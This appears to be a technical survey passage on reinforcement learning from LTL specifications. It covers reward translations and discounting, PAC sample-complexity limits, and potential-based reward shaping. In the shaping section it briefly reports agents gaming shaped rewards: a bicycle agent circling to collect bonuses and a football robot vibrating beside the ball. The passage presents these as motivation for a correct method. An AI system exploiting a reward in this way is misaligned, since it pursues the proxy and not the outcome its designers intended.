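Specifications with a deadline avoid the threshold. Suppose the task is to reach g within 80 steps, every episode lasts exactly 80 steps, and the learner gets a reward of 1 at the end if it succeeded. The expected reward is then the satisfaction probability. Discounting multiplies every return by the same factor, γ⁷⁹, so any γ above 0 keeps the policies in the right order. The learner's state has to include the time, since the best action may depend on how many steps are left. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a terminal reward of this kind. It compiles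 each objective, written in a temporal logic for finite sequences, into an automaton and bases the reward on whether the automaton accepts the complete path.

The reward in this example has no threshold, but it is still as sparse as possible, with one number per episode. If the engineer drops the deadline, the task becomes "eventually g", and the slow queue problem returns.

### What a higher ζ costs

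Each accepting transition in a loop ends the run with probability 1 − ζ, so the robot reaches the sink after 1/(1 − ζ) accepting transitions on average. The table also gives the chance that an 80-step episode ends in the sink if every step is an accepting transition. The last column, explained below, isn't from the papers.

| ζ | Accepting transitions before the sink, on average | Chance that an 80-step episode ends in the sink | Rounds before a planner settles on shuttling |
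|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 99.98% | 22 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 55% | 220 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 7.7% | 2,198 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 0.8% | 21,973 |

The last column is for the four-cell robot with p = 0.9. A planner is given the transition probabilities, starts all values at 0, and applies the Bellman equation to every state in each round, without discounting. It doesn't have to explore, and its updates contain no noise. From the second round on, it still chooses to gamble, because cell 2 has an accepting transition at every step and so its value rises faster. The 10% risk of failure outweighs this faster start only once the value of cell 2 is close to its upper limit.

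Every ζ is faithful for this robot. If an engineer picks ζ = 0.9999 because some other environment might need it, the planner takes a thousand times as many rounds to find the same policy as it would at ζ = 0.9. This supports the argument's conclusion, at least for methods that pass values back one step at a time.

Chang and Bansal give a general reason for the slowdown. They study undiscounted learning in environments where every policy ends the run with probability 1. Let T be the longest expected time to the end of the run, over all policies and starting states. If each state's error is measured relative to the longest expected time from that state, each application of the Bellman equation multiplies the error by at most 1 − 1/T. This factor plays the role of the discount factor in the usual convergence proof. If runs also end in *trap*, the four-cell robot meets their condition, and T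 is 2/(1 − ζ), which is 20 steps at ζ = 0.9 and 20,000 at ζ = 0.9999. Raising ζ therefore weakens the contraction by making runs longer, even when γ is 1.

### What bootstrapping recovers

At ζ = 0.9999, fewer than 1% of the 80-step episodes end in the sink. A learner that scores whole episodes and treats the time limit as a failure would therefore give a value of only 0.008 to a policy that always succeeds, no matter how many episodes the learner ran.

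Q-learning does better because it bootstraps: it updates each estimate using its current estimate for the next state. These estimates carry over from one episode to the next, so many short episodes can replace one long run. The software must still use the next state's estimate when it cuts an episode off.

An example is an environment with a single state, whose only action returns to that state and is an accepting transition. In the sink version at γ = 1, the correct value is 1, and each update multiplies the error by 1 − α(1 − ζ) on average. With α = 0.1 and ζ = 0.9999, halving the error takes about 69,000 updates, or 870 episodes of 80 steps. At ζ = 0.9 it takes 69 updates, or about seven episodes, because the sink ends each episode after about ten updates. Bootstrapping therefore makes a high ζ practical in a small environment, but the number of updates needed still grows in proportion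 to 1/(1 − ζ).

The learner must also carry the value back from the loop to the start, and the order of its updates affects how quickly this happens, as it did in Chang and Bansal's benchmark with the distant goal. With their learning rate of 1/N, the first update of each entry copies the next state's value, so one backward pass can carry the reward to the start. The update order therefore causes some of the delay that seems to come from the reward.

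### Sparse rewards and noisy rewards

Total reward and acceptance discounting give a reward at the first accepting transition and rank policies exactly as the sink version does. So a faithful reward doesn't have to be sparse after the first accepting transition.

Convergence is still slow with the denser rewards. They multiply every value in the planner's calculation by 1/(1 − ζ), which leaves every comparison the same, so the planner needs just as many rounds. In the single-state loop, the learner gets its first reward at once, but the average error shrinks at the same rate as before, so learning the loop's value takes just as long.

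Total reward adds noise as well. With a fixed learning rate of 0.1, its estimate for the single-state loop keeps fluctuating around the correct value, with a standard deviation of about 23% of that value for any ζ close to 1. This makes it hard to tell apart two policies whose satisfaction probabilities differ by 5%. Halving the fluctuation requires a learning rate about a quarter as large, and the estimate then takes four times as many updates to converge.

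Acceptance discounting avoids this noise, but only with a learner that allows the discount to vary.

### When a higher ζ makes learning easier

Hahn and colleagues' experiment on their *deferred* environment doesn't fit the argument so well. The environment has 41 states and a single decision, at the start. Action a leads into a chain whose transitions are all accepting, but it always ends up failing the specification. Action b leads through a chain with no accepting transitions to an accepting loop, so it always satisfies the specification.

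They trained Q-learning with the sink scheme for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps at each value of ζ and averaged the results of five experiments. For low values of ζ, Q-learning gave both actions nearly the same value. Their software treated this as a tie and chose between the actions at random, so the satisfaction probability was 0.5. As ζ rose, the estimate for action a fell until the software no longer treated the values as tied, and the satisfaction probability jumped to 1. The estimate continued to fall and reached action a's true satisfaction probability of 0 at ζ = 0.9999.

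Every ζ between 0 and 1 is faithful here because b succeeds with probability 1, so the jump is not a threshold for faithfulness. Raising ζ instead increases the difference the learner has to detect. If the chain after a has 20 accepting transitions, a earns 1 − ζ²⁰ and b earns 1, a difference of about 0.000001 at ζ = 0.5, 0.01 at ζ = 0.8 and 0.12 at ζ = 0.9.

Exact faithfulness requires only that the better policy earn more reward. For a learner to find that policy, the difference in reward must also be larger than the errors in the learner's estimates, a condition we could call numerical faithfulness. In this example, if the estimates are off by up to 0.05 in total, ζ must be above about 0.86.

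So up to a point, raising ζ made learning more effective here. Even the highest ζ did no visible harm, since Hahn and colleagues report a value of 1 for b at every ζ, including 0.9999. That is plausible given bootstrapping and 1.6 million training steps. In a larger environment, where the learner rarely reaches the loop, the same ζ could do much more harm.

A γ close to 1 also creates a numerical problem. Hahn and colleagues describe a state with two actions that both return to it, only one of which is accepting. Without discounting, both actions have the value 1, because a robot that takes the non-accepting action now can still take the accepting one later. These values are correct, but because they are equal, a robot that picks an action with the highest value may always choose the non-accepting one and never succeed. The software avoids this by choosing at random among all the actions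 with the highest value.

Discounting breaks the tie by making idling worth γ times as much as acting. The difference is 1% at γ = 0.99 but only 0.001% at γ = 0.99999, so the lower discount factor makes the right policy easier to find here.

### Which limit comes first

For Q-learning to work, as Hahn and colleagues point out, the learning rate α has to go to 0 before γ goes to 1.

A dead end shows why. Suppose a robot can only idle there, so the correct value is 0, but the estimate starts at 1. Each update multiplies the estimate by

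1 − α(1 − γ).

For any fixed γ below 1, such as 0.99 or 0.999, the estimate goes to 0 as the updates continue, provided α shrinks at the usual pace. The limit as γ approaches 1 is therefore also 0. If γ goes to 1 first, the factor becomes 1 and the estimate stays at 1 whatever α is. Xuan and colleagues showed that any value solves the Bellman equation in this case.

Suppose an engineer changes both parameters during a single training run, setting α to 1/n and γ to 1 − 1/n at the n-th update, from the second update on. Each update then multiplies the error by 1 − 1/n², and the product of all these factors is ½, so half of the original error never goes away. If γ rises much more slowly, as 1 − 1/ln n from the third update on, the error vanishes, but only about as fast as 1/ln n. The rounds in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* keep the steps in order by solving each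 discounted problem to within a set error before raising γ.

ζ has to come last. For the four-cell robot with p = 0.9, the sink version ranks shuttling first only if γ is high enough for the chosen ζ:

| ζ | γ must be above |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.986 |
| 0.99 | 0.9987 |
| 0.999 | 0.99987 |
| 0.9999 | 0.999987 |

Suppose an engineer uses γ = 0.999 and ζ = 0.99, which works. If she raises ζ to 0.999 as a precaution and leaves γ alone, the robot will gamble. This happens because, with γ fixed, acceptance discounting turns into a constant reward per accepting transition as ζ approaches 1, and that reward is unfaithful.

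*Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* separates two errors. Failing runs collect some reward before they fail, and successful runs lose some of theirs to discounting. A higher ζ reduces the first error, and a higher γ reduces the second. Bozkurt and colleagues require (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) to go to 0, so γ approaches 1 faster than γ_B does, which keeps the loss from discounting small.

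### A schedule instead of one safe setting

The argument applies to fixed settings, but a learner can also start with a low setting and raise it. Palasamudram and colleagues do something similar for reachability. In stage k, their algorithm assumes that the smallest transition probability is 1/2ᵏ and aims for a policy within 1/2ᵏ of the best, with a failure probability of at most 1/2ᵏ. Eventually 1/2ᵏ is no larger than the true smallest transition probability and is smaller than the gap between the best policies and the next best. So, as in the rounds with increasing γ, with probability 1 all but finitely many stages return an optimal policy.

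One could apply the same idea to ζ by halving 1 − ζ at each stage. If a stage's learning time is proportional to 1/(1 − ζ), all the stages up to the first adequate one together take less than four times as long as a single stage at the threshold. Not knowing the threshold would then multiply the learning time by less than four, compared with a thousand for the four-cell robot. This calculation is not a proof, which would also have to keep α and γ in the right order.

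Even with a schedule, the engineer can't tell when the adequate stage has arrived. A loop with a tiny chance of breaking looks like one that never breaks, and no choice of reward changes that. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) illustrates this with the two-discount scheme. It varied a transition probability p and measured how many samples Q-learning needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy. The number grew exponentially as p fell. Not all of this is due to the reward, since any learner needs about 1/p tries to see such a transition even once.

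### Doing without faithfulness

An engineer may not need a faithful reward in a benign environment. If all successful runs take accepting transitions equally often, a fixed reward per accepting transition ranks stationary policies correctly under the average reward. A moderately high discount factor γ may then be enough.

The 2020 comparison by Hahn and colleagues suggests that the choice of discount factor matters little in many small test environments. Besides γ = 0.99999, they tried lower values, which gave "very similar results". Neither the danger of a low γ nor the drawback of a high one was apparent, but they picked the best settings from a large search, which could hide both.

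To know that an environment is benign, the engineer has to know something about its loops and risks. That knowledge would often let her choose an adequate ζ, so the unfaithful reward saves her less work than it seems to.

She can also change the specification. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) studies a version of LTL that discounts satisfaction over time. Small changes in the transition probabilities then don't drastically change which policies are near-optimal, and a learner doesn't need to know those probabilities in advance. The difficulty disappears because very late success counts for little, which is acceptable only if the engineer cares about delay.

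### What is forced

No single discounted reward is faithful for "eventually g" in every environment, so a learner also needs a parameter chosen with some knowledge of the environment, a schedule that never ends, or knowledge of which transitions are possible. Chang and Bansal need the last of these to collapse end components before they can drop both ζ and γ. A learner with none of the three will be wrong in some environment, however dense its rewards are.

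The long wait for a first reward comes from the sink version, and acceptance discounting can avoid the noise from the coins. The planner slows down a thousandfold because it combines a fixed, cautious ζ with one-step updates. A planner that solves the Bellman equations for a whole policy at once, as a system of linear equations, would not need more rounds merely because ζ is closer to 1. But it would need to know or estimate the transition probabilities, and rare transitions would still take just as long to observe.

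## Limits on guaranteed learning speed

The time it takes to observe a rare transition limits every learner, including one that uses no reward. So for a specification like "eventually g", no reward can guarantee a near-optimal policy after a number of samples fixed in advance.

### A promise made before training

The usual form of such a guarantee is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, or PAC-MDP when the learner acts in a Markov decision process. The engineer chooses an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ. The learner takes N samples, each consisting of one action and the state it leads to, and returns a policy. The policy's value must be within ε of the best possible value with probability at least 1 − δ. For a specification, a policy's value is the probability that it satisfies the specification.

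N may depend on ε, δ, the specification and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities. The guarantee is *efficient* if N grows only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. With such a guarantee, an engineer could work out N before training, stop after N samples, and be 90% confident that the policy is within, say, 0.05 of the best. The convergence theorem for Q-learning doesn't provide such an N, because it only covers the limit of infinitely many samples.

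Alur and colleagues use a slightly different version, in which the learner outputs a new policy after every sample and never stops. With probability at least 1 − δ, at most N of these policies may be more than ε worse than the best policy.

### Two levers

A robot stands in a cell with two levers, one good and one bad, and the learner doesn't know which is which. Each pull of the good lever opens a door to a cell labeled g with probability p. Each pull of the bad lever drops the robot into a dead end with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. The specification is F g (eventually reach g), so always pulling the good lever succeeds with probability 1 and always pulling the bad one with probability 0.

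This example adds levers to the one in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* by Yang, Littman and Carbin. If p is one in a million, the probability that nothing has happened after 100,000 pulls is (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. In that case, the learner's record is the same whichever lever is good, so the learner can only guess.

To turn this into a bound, compare the environment where the left lever is good with the one where the right lever is good. Any policy's satisfaction probabilities in the two environments add up to 1, because the pull that finally moves the robot leads to g in one environment and to the dead end in the other. For ε below ½, no policy can therefore be within ε of the best in both. If nothing has happened during training, the learner returns a bad policy with probability at least ½ in at least one of the environments. Its total failure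 probability there is at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ, which must not exceed δ. So

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

The table gives this bound for δ = 0.1.

| p | Chance that 100,000 pulls show nothing | Pulls needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.005% | 16,000 |
| 0.00001 | 37% | 161,000 |
| 0.000001 | 90% | 1.6 million |
| 0.0000001 | 99% | 16 million |

Every row has the same three states and two actions, so any N based only on the numbers of states and actions, ε, δ and the specification is too small for some p. Better exploration wouldn't help, because Yang and colleagues prove the bound even for a learner that can put the robot in any state and try any action there.

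### Every specification without a deadline

Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL specification has an efficient PAC learner if and only if it is *finitary*, meaning that for some number H, the first H labels of any run determine whether the run succeeds. "Reach g within 80 steps" is finitary, but F g, "never b", GF g and the petrol task are not.

The proof relabels the lever environment to suit the specification. For GF g, it puts the label g on the cell with the levers and the cell behind the door, but not on the dead end. The robot sees g at every step while it pulls levers, but this doesn't determine whether it satisfies GF g, since it may go on seeing g forever or never see it again. With probability 1 it eventually leaves, and it satisfies GF g exactly when it leaves through the door. Yang and colleagues show that every non-finitary specification has a similar repeating pattern. Repeating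 the pattern forever either satisfies or violates the specification, but after any finite number of repetitions some continuation has the opposite result.

For a finitary specification, missing a rare transition does little harm. In an 80-step task, a transition with a one-in-a-million chance per step occurs with probability at most 0.00008. Yang and colleagues prove that these specifications are learnable by using the same kind of reward as in the earlier deadline example and applying an existing PAC algorithm for fixed-length episodes. The algorithm's sample bound contains a term proportional to H⁴, where H is the episode length. If the engineer sets a deadline of a million steps to give the lever robot a reasonable chance, H⁴ is 10²⁴.

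Their experiment with the two-discount scheme and Q-learning, mentioned earlier, was one of 15 in the lever environment. They combined each of five reward schemes (the sink version, total reward, acceptance discounting, two discount factors, and a fixed reward per accepting transition) with Q-learning and two related algorithms. The number of samples needed depended on p in all 15 experiments.

### Staying safe

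Alur and colleagues independently proved a similar theorem for "never b". In their example, the robot can rest in its starting cell or move permanently to a shelter. In one environment, resting is safe, but each step in the shelter leads to b with a tiny probability. In the other, the risks are swapped. The best policy is to rest forever in the first environment and to move to the shelter at once in the second, and no policy is close to the best in both.

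Suppose a learner is guaranteed, with probability 90%, to produce at most 50,000 bad policies. Suppose also that the risk is one in a million, and that the learner runs for 100,001 samples in a third environment where both places are perfectly safe. Each of its 100,001 policies is bad for at least one of the two risky environments, so the policies can't meet the 50,000 limit for both.

A risky environment produces the same record as the safe one with probability about 90%. The learner's guarantee also holds there with probability at least 90%, so both happen with probability at least 80%. In the safe environment, the policies must therefore meet the limit for resting and the limit for sheltering, each with probability at least 80%. This is impossible, because they can't meet both limits in the same run. If the guaranteed number is larger than 50,000, a smaller risk gives the same contradiction.

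Alur and colleagues add that a modified proof covers "eventually g". They conclude that no PAC-MDP learner exists for average reward, because the two-state reward machine for "never b" makes the average reward equal to the satisfaction probability. So a faithful translation to average reward can't provide a sample bound fixed in advance.

Yang and colleagues prove that each non-finitary specification is unlearnable. This is stronger in one respect than the result of Alur and colleagues, who show that no learner works for all safety specifications, because a single unlearnable specification is enough to rule out such a learner.

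### What a guarantee for discounted reward is worth

Discounted reward does have efficient PAC-MDP learners. As Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) explain in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, small changes to the transition probabilities change the discounted return only slightly. At γ = 0.99, almost all the weight falls on the first few hundred steps. With rewards between 0 and 1, an event with a one-in-a-million chance per step can therefore change the return by only about 0.01% of its maximum, so a learner that never sees the event can still be close to optimal.

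Suppose the lever robot receives a reward of 1 when it reaches g. At γ = 0.99 and p = 10⁻⁶, the good lever has a return of about 0.0001 and the bad lever 0. A PAC learner with ε = 0.01 meets its guarantee whichever lever it chooses, even though the good lever succeeds with probability 1 and the bad lever with probability 0. The guarantee on return therefore does not carry over to the specification.

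As in the queue example, the engineer can raise γ, but she needs to know p to choose it. For the good lever to have a return of at least ½, γ must be at least 1/(1 + p), which is about 0.999999. At that γ, the learner can no longer do well without seeing the event, so it needs enough samples to see it.

The same applies to the sink scheme and its relatives. Yang and colleagues conjecture that these rewards are PAC-learnable for any fixed parameters. But the threshold for ζ depends on the environment, and so does how close a policy must come to the best reward to have a good satisfaction probability.

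### Knowing the smallest probability

Learners can give guarantees if the engineer supplies some of the missing information, such as a lower bound p_min on all the nonzero transition probabilities. Brázdil and colleagues (2014) and Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019) both used this bound for the task of reaching a target.

With such a bound, a learner can rule out transitions it hasn't seen. If an action can exit a loop, the chance that n tries all fail to exit is at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. If the learner sees no exit, it can treat the loop as closed once this chance is below 1%, which takes 459 tries at p_min = 0.01 and 4.6 million at p_min = 10⁻⁶.

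An engineer who wrote the simulator may be able to read p_min off the code, for instance if she programmed the robot's wheels to slip 10% of the time. For a physical robot, p_min can be no larger than the probability of the rarest fault that can occur, and she is often testing to discover that fault. The bound also applies to transitions that make no difference to the task, so one harmless but rare event can make the guaranteed learning speed much lower.

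A learner can instead report how well it has done. According to Yang and colleagues, the 2019 algorithm works within a time budget and returns a policy along with its own value of ε, which may be 1, in which case nothing is guaranteed.

Fu and Topcu (2014) assume that the engineer knows which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. That knowledge would solve the lever task without any samples, because only the good lever can lead to g. But if either lever could lead to either place and only the odds differed, such as two in a million for g and one in a million for the dead end, the learner would again have to wait for the rare events. This may be why Fu and Topcu's guarantee also depends on how long the environment takes to reach a steady state, a dependence that Yang and colleagues point out.

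Perez and colleagues also list a 2022 PAC algorithm by Voloshin and colleagues, which they say assumes a sampler that can try any action in any state. It must also make another assumption, because the lower bound for the lever environment applies to learners with such a sampler.

### Knowing how soon a run settles

Perez and colleagues replace p_min with a measure of time. Under a fixed positional policy, a run eventually settles in a closed set of states and keeps visiting all of them. The *ε-recurrence time* T is the smallest number of steps in which the run has probability at least 1 − ε of visiting every state of such a set twice. An environment's T is the largest value over all positional policies. So after T steps, the states that a run keeps revisiting are probably the ones it will revisit forever.

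In the lever environment with p = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 0.05, T is about 3 million, so a guarantee whose sample bound grows with T does not contradict the impossibility theorems.

Their algorithm, ω-PAC, estimates the transition probabilities and uses no reward, so it can work directly with a Rabin automaton. It repeats these steps:

1. Treat every state-action pair with fewer than k samples as if it led to certain success.
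2. Compute the policy with the highest satisfaction probability in this optimistic model.
3. Follow that policy in the real environment for T steps from the start, and update the counts.

Optimism drives the exploration, since the policy heads for pairs that the learner hasn't tried enough. The algorithm stops when the policy can reach only well-sampled pairs within T steps. Let |S| and |A| be the numbers of product states and actions. With

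k = ln(2|S||A|/δ) · |S|²T² / (2ε²),

rounded up, the returned policy is within 6ε of the best satisfaction probability, except with probability δ. Before it stops, the algorithm may also follow policies that are more than 9ε below the best. Except with probability 2δ, it does so for a number of steps that grows as |S|³|A|T³/ε⁴, apart from logarithmic factors. Doubling T makes this bound about eight times as large.

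The ω-PAC paper tests its algorithm on a small grid where a robot must keep visiting two cells and avoid a trap. The product has 12 states and 4 actions, with T = 19, ε = 1/20 and δ = 1/10. The formula gives a k of about 71 million samples per state-action pair, or up to 3.4 billion over all 48 pairs, and the guarantee is only for a policy within 0.3 of the best. Training took about 40 minutes. Every policy observed was optimal, and the paper suggests that k may be larger than necessary in practice.

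A second test, on a chain of eight states, supports this. In each state the robot can either move on or try for success, and the chance of success halves from one state to the next. The formula gives a k of about 43 million, but in 20 runs for each k tested, much smaller values were usually enough.

An engineer could sometimes estimate T from experience, for example if she knows that a delivery robot completes any regular route within an hour. But T covers every positional policy, including absurd ones no engineer has watched, and a single slow policy can make it very large. Observation alone can't confirm her estimate either, because a loop with a rare exit looks like one with no exit.

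If she knows p_min, she can calculate an upper limit on T:

T ≤ 2|S| · log(ε/2) / log(1 − p_minᴺ), with N = |S|.

This limit is far too loose to use. If we take the smallest probability on the grid to be 0.2 (the robot's chance of staying put), the limit is about 22 billion steps, while the true value is 19.

For the special case of reaching a target, Palasamudram and colleagues cite a 2024 guarantee by three of their group, Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee. It uses the *expected conditional distance*, presumably the average number of steps to the target in the runs that reach it. If so, this distance is about a million for the good lever, and the engineer would again need to know p to supply it. Palasamudram and colleagues say that all such parameters are typically unknown.

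### Guessing the parameter

The impossibility theorems rule out a fixed N, but they allow learners that are eventually right. Le and colleagues achieve this using average reward. Palasamudram and colleagues achieve it for the task of reaching a target, using the staged guesses of p_min mentioned earlier.

In each stage, the learner runs simulations and calculates a lower bound L and an upper bound U on the highest probability of reaching the target. It reduces the observed frequency of each transition by a safety margin. For L, it assumes the leftover probability leads to failure, and for U, it assumes the leftover probability leads to success. It also merges each end component into a single state, because U could otherwise stay at 1 in a loop that never reaches the target.

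With p = 10⁻⁶, the guess of 1/2ᵏ first drops below p in stage k = 20, and the guarantee for a single stage applies from then on. Exact optimality also depends on the gap between the best positional policies and the next best. Palasamudram and colleagues prove that if this gap isn't zero, it is at least

(2D)^(−2|A||S|) · 2^(−2|S|),

where D is the largest common denominator of the probabilities for any one state and action. For the lever environment, this bound would put the last necessary stage at 258. The true gap is 1, so stage 20 is already enough.

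The number of simulations in the proof is also extremely conservative. The proof assumes that a single simulation includes the rarest transition with a probability of only (μp_k/|A|)^|S|, where p_k is the current guess and μ is the chance of a random action. With μ = 0.1, this probability is about 10⁻²² for the lever environment in stage 20, so the proof would need more than 10²² simulations in that stage alone.

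Their experiments look much better. They adjusted the algorithm for speed and ran it ten times on each of nine standard benchmarks, with a limit of 36 hours per run. The policies reached their final accuracy in stage 2 at the median and in stage 2.3 on average. (On one benchmark, Zeroconf, the best probability of reaching the target is 0, so every policy is optimal.)

However, the researchers could recognise the good policies because they knew the right answers. An engineer in an unknown environment would have to rely on L and U, which only began to converge around stage 16 on the Dining Philosophers benchmark.

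These bounds can also be wrong while the guess for p_min is too high. In stage 10, the learner assumes that no transition is rarer than about one in a thousand. If it has pulled both levers tens of thousands of times by then and nothing has happened, it treats the cell as a closed loop and lowers U to 0, although the best satisfaction probability is 1.

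## Making rewards denser without changing what is optimal

No reward can shorten a learner's wait for a rare transition. But a learner may also be slow because it earns nothing, and so gets no guidance, until its first accepting transition. Engineers often add small rewards for steps in the right direction, a practice called *reward shaping*. If chosen carelessly, these rewards can change which behavior is optimal.

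### Riding in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent received a reward for riding towards the goal and no penalty for riding away. It learned to ride around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal.

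The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) give a simplified version with numbers. There are four positions in a row, each step between them gives a reward of −1, and the step from the last position to the goal gives 100. Suppose every step forward between positions also earns a bonus of 3. Riding straight to the goal then earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. Riding one step forward and one step back earns 2 − 1 = 1, so without discounting, an agent that repeats this forever earns more than any agent that reaches the goal.

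Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace such errors to the form of the added reward. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) recounts another of their cases, in which a football robot was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate. The loop has only two states, touching and not touching. Making contact earns a reward and breaking contact carries no penalty, so the robot gains reward with every vibration.

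### Paying back the bonus

The remedy of Ng and colleagues is to charge the agent for losing ground. The engineer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and adds to the reward for each step from s to s′ the amount

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent receives the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays back the potential of the state it leaves. Over the first n steps of a run s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

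(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + γⁿ⁻¹(γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)) = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀),

because every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. In a finite environment Φ is bounded, so for γ below 1 the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) tends to 0. Shaping therefore changes the return of every run by −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does.

Shaping subtracts the same amount from every policy's return, so it preserves the ranking of all policies and the differences between their returns, as well as which policies are optimal. A shaped reward is therefore faithful, order-preserving or robust exactly when the original reward is, so shaping can't repair an unfaithful reward.

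A robot walks through three states, from *home* to *corridor* to *door*. At the door it can *enter*, which earns 1 and ends the run, or *turn back*, which takes it home. For γ = 0.9, we can compare a plain bonus of 0.5 for each step towards the door with a potential that is 0 at home, 0.5 in the corridor, 1 at the door and 0 once the run has ended.

| Step | Task reward | Plain bonus | Shaping reward |
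|---|---|---|---|
| home to corridor | 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| corridor to door | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| door to home | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| door to end of run | 1 | 0 | −1 |

| Policy | Return from the task alone | With the plain bonus | With shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter | 0.81 | 1.76 | 0.81 |
| Circle forever | 0 | 3.51 | 0 |

The plain bonus makes circling twice as profitable as entering. With shaping, the learner also gets a reward on its first step, but turning back costs it everything it has gained. (The returns in the last column match those from the task alone because Φ is 0 at home.)

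Parr's lecture *Shaping* (2024) adds that the potential form is also necessary, because any other added reward changes the optimal policy in some environment. This matters for reward translations, which have to work when the transition probabilities are unknown. Someone who knows the environment can use a wider range of reward changes, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all those that preserve the optimal policies.

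How much shaping helps depends on Φ. If Φ(s) were the highest return available from s, every state would have an optimal value of 0 in the shaped task, and a planner that started with all values at 0 would already have the optimal ones. Engineers who need a learner don't know those returns, so they guess them, usually from distances. In one experiment that Klassen describes, an agent had to collect four flags in order and then reach a goal, five subgoals in all. With n subgoals done, one guess at the value was −t · (4.5 − n)/5, where t is roughly the number of steps the agent would need to reach the goal directly. A bad guess can slow learning and waste exploration, as Parr notes, but it doesn't change the optimal policy.

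*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that, for a table-based learner, adding the shaping reward F has the same effect as starting each entry Q(s, a) higher by Φ(s). Such a learner can therefore get any benefit of shaping by using better starting values instead.

Because the shaping rewards cancel out, the engineer can't use them to express a goal that matters for its own sake, such as low energy use. The reward for that goal has to stay in the objective. To include such rewards, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2023), in *Omega-Regular Reward Machines*, combine the numerical rewards of a reward machine with an omega-regular specification, and learn policies within ε of the best.

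### When only accepting transitions discount

The proof needs the discount in F to be the same as the discount the learner applies. Under acceptance discounting, the shaping reward must therefore be

ζΦ(s′) − Φ(s) at an accepting transition, and Φ(s′) − Φ(s) at any other step.

Using the second form everywhere can change which policy is optimal even when ζ is 0.99, as the four-cell robot shows. (This calculation isn't from the papers.) With p = 0.9, shuttling earns 100 and gambling earns 90. Suppose the engineer gives cell 2 a potential of 100, because a robot there is certain to succeed, and gives every other state a potential of 0. With the correct form, a successful gamble earns 1 + 99 = 100 and each later step in cell 2 earns 1 + 99 − 100 = 0, so gambling is still worth 90. With the second form everywhere, a successful gamble earns 1 + 100 and each later step still earns 1, for a total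 of 200. Gambling is then worth 180, which is more than shuttling earns, so the robot gambles.

In the sink version, the shaping reward subtracts the robot's potential when the run ends. Software that resets the environment at that point without this subtraction has the same error.

There is a second difficulty. After n steps that include k accepting transitions, the shaping rewards add up to

ζᵏΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

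The first term vanishes if the run succeeds, because k grows without limit, but it remains if the run stops taking accepting transitions. Suppose the best policy succeeds half the time and its failing runs take no accepting transitions, so it is worth 50 at ζ = 0.99. If a waiting cell on the way has a potential of 60, a robot that walks there and stays keeps the 60 and earns more than the best policy.

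One solution is to use potentials that are never positive, such as minus the distance to the next g. The leftover term can then only lower the return of a failing run. This is enough if some policy succeeds with probability 1, since that policy has no failing runs whose return could be lowered.

The more general solution is to discount ordinary steps too, with γ just below 1, and to include γ in both forms of F. The leftover then shrinks to zero, but slowly. At γ = 0.99999, if a robot waits 80 steps in that cell, its leftover of 60 shrinks by only about 0.05. By Wiewiora's equivalence, this is the earlier problem of initial estimates that are too high in a place where they can hardly fall.

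### Potentials from the automaton

Hahn and colleagues call their total-reward version "shaping", but it still gives the learner no reward before its first accepting transition.

An engineer can fill that gap by basing Φ on the automaton state. For the coffee delivery task, she could set Φ to 0 before the robot has coffee and 0.5 afterwards. Picking up the coffee then earns about 0.5, and stepping on a decoration while carrying it loses 0.5. This doesn't work for the four-cell robot, because its automaton stays in *safe* throughout a successful run, so the potential is the same whether the robot is about to reach g or far away. "Again and again" specifications often have tiny automata like this, and the engineer then has to base the potential on the environment.

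Even a potential that fits the task may not speed up learning. *RECREG* (2026), which develops a method for keeping learners safe during training, tried automatic shaping for reward machines. The shaping made the method's learning slightly less stable, and the learner settled on a suboptimal policy. With a second algorithm, the policy collapsed to the safest one available, which earns no reward. A different shaping reward, modelled on cycle experience replay, improved both learners. If the software applied the formula correctly, the automatic shaping hindered learning without changing which policies were optimal. These results come from only one gridworld.

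### Using each step several times

A learner can also learn more from each step without any change to the reward. The automaton is part of the software, so after each real step from s to s′ the learner can work out what would have happened from every other automaton state. Suppose the coffee robot walks into the office empty-handed. It earns nothing, but the same step with coffee would have earned 1, so the learner can update the entry for "with coffee" too. This way it can learn how to finish the delivery before it has ever found the coffee.

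This *counterfactual experience* leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The environment's move from s to s′ doesn't depend on the automaton state, so each imagined step has the same probability as it would in the real product. Q-learning therefore receives more samples with the correct probabilities, and its convergence theorem still applies. For a limit-deterministic automaton, the learner can also update its estimates for jumps without moving in the environment, since a jump changes only the automaton state.

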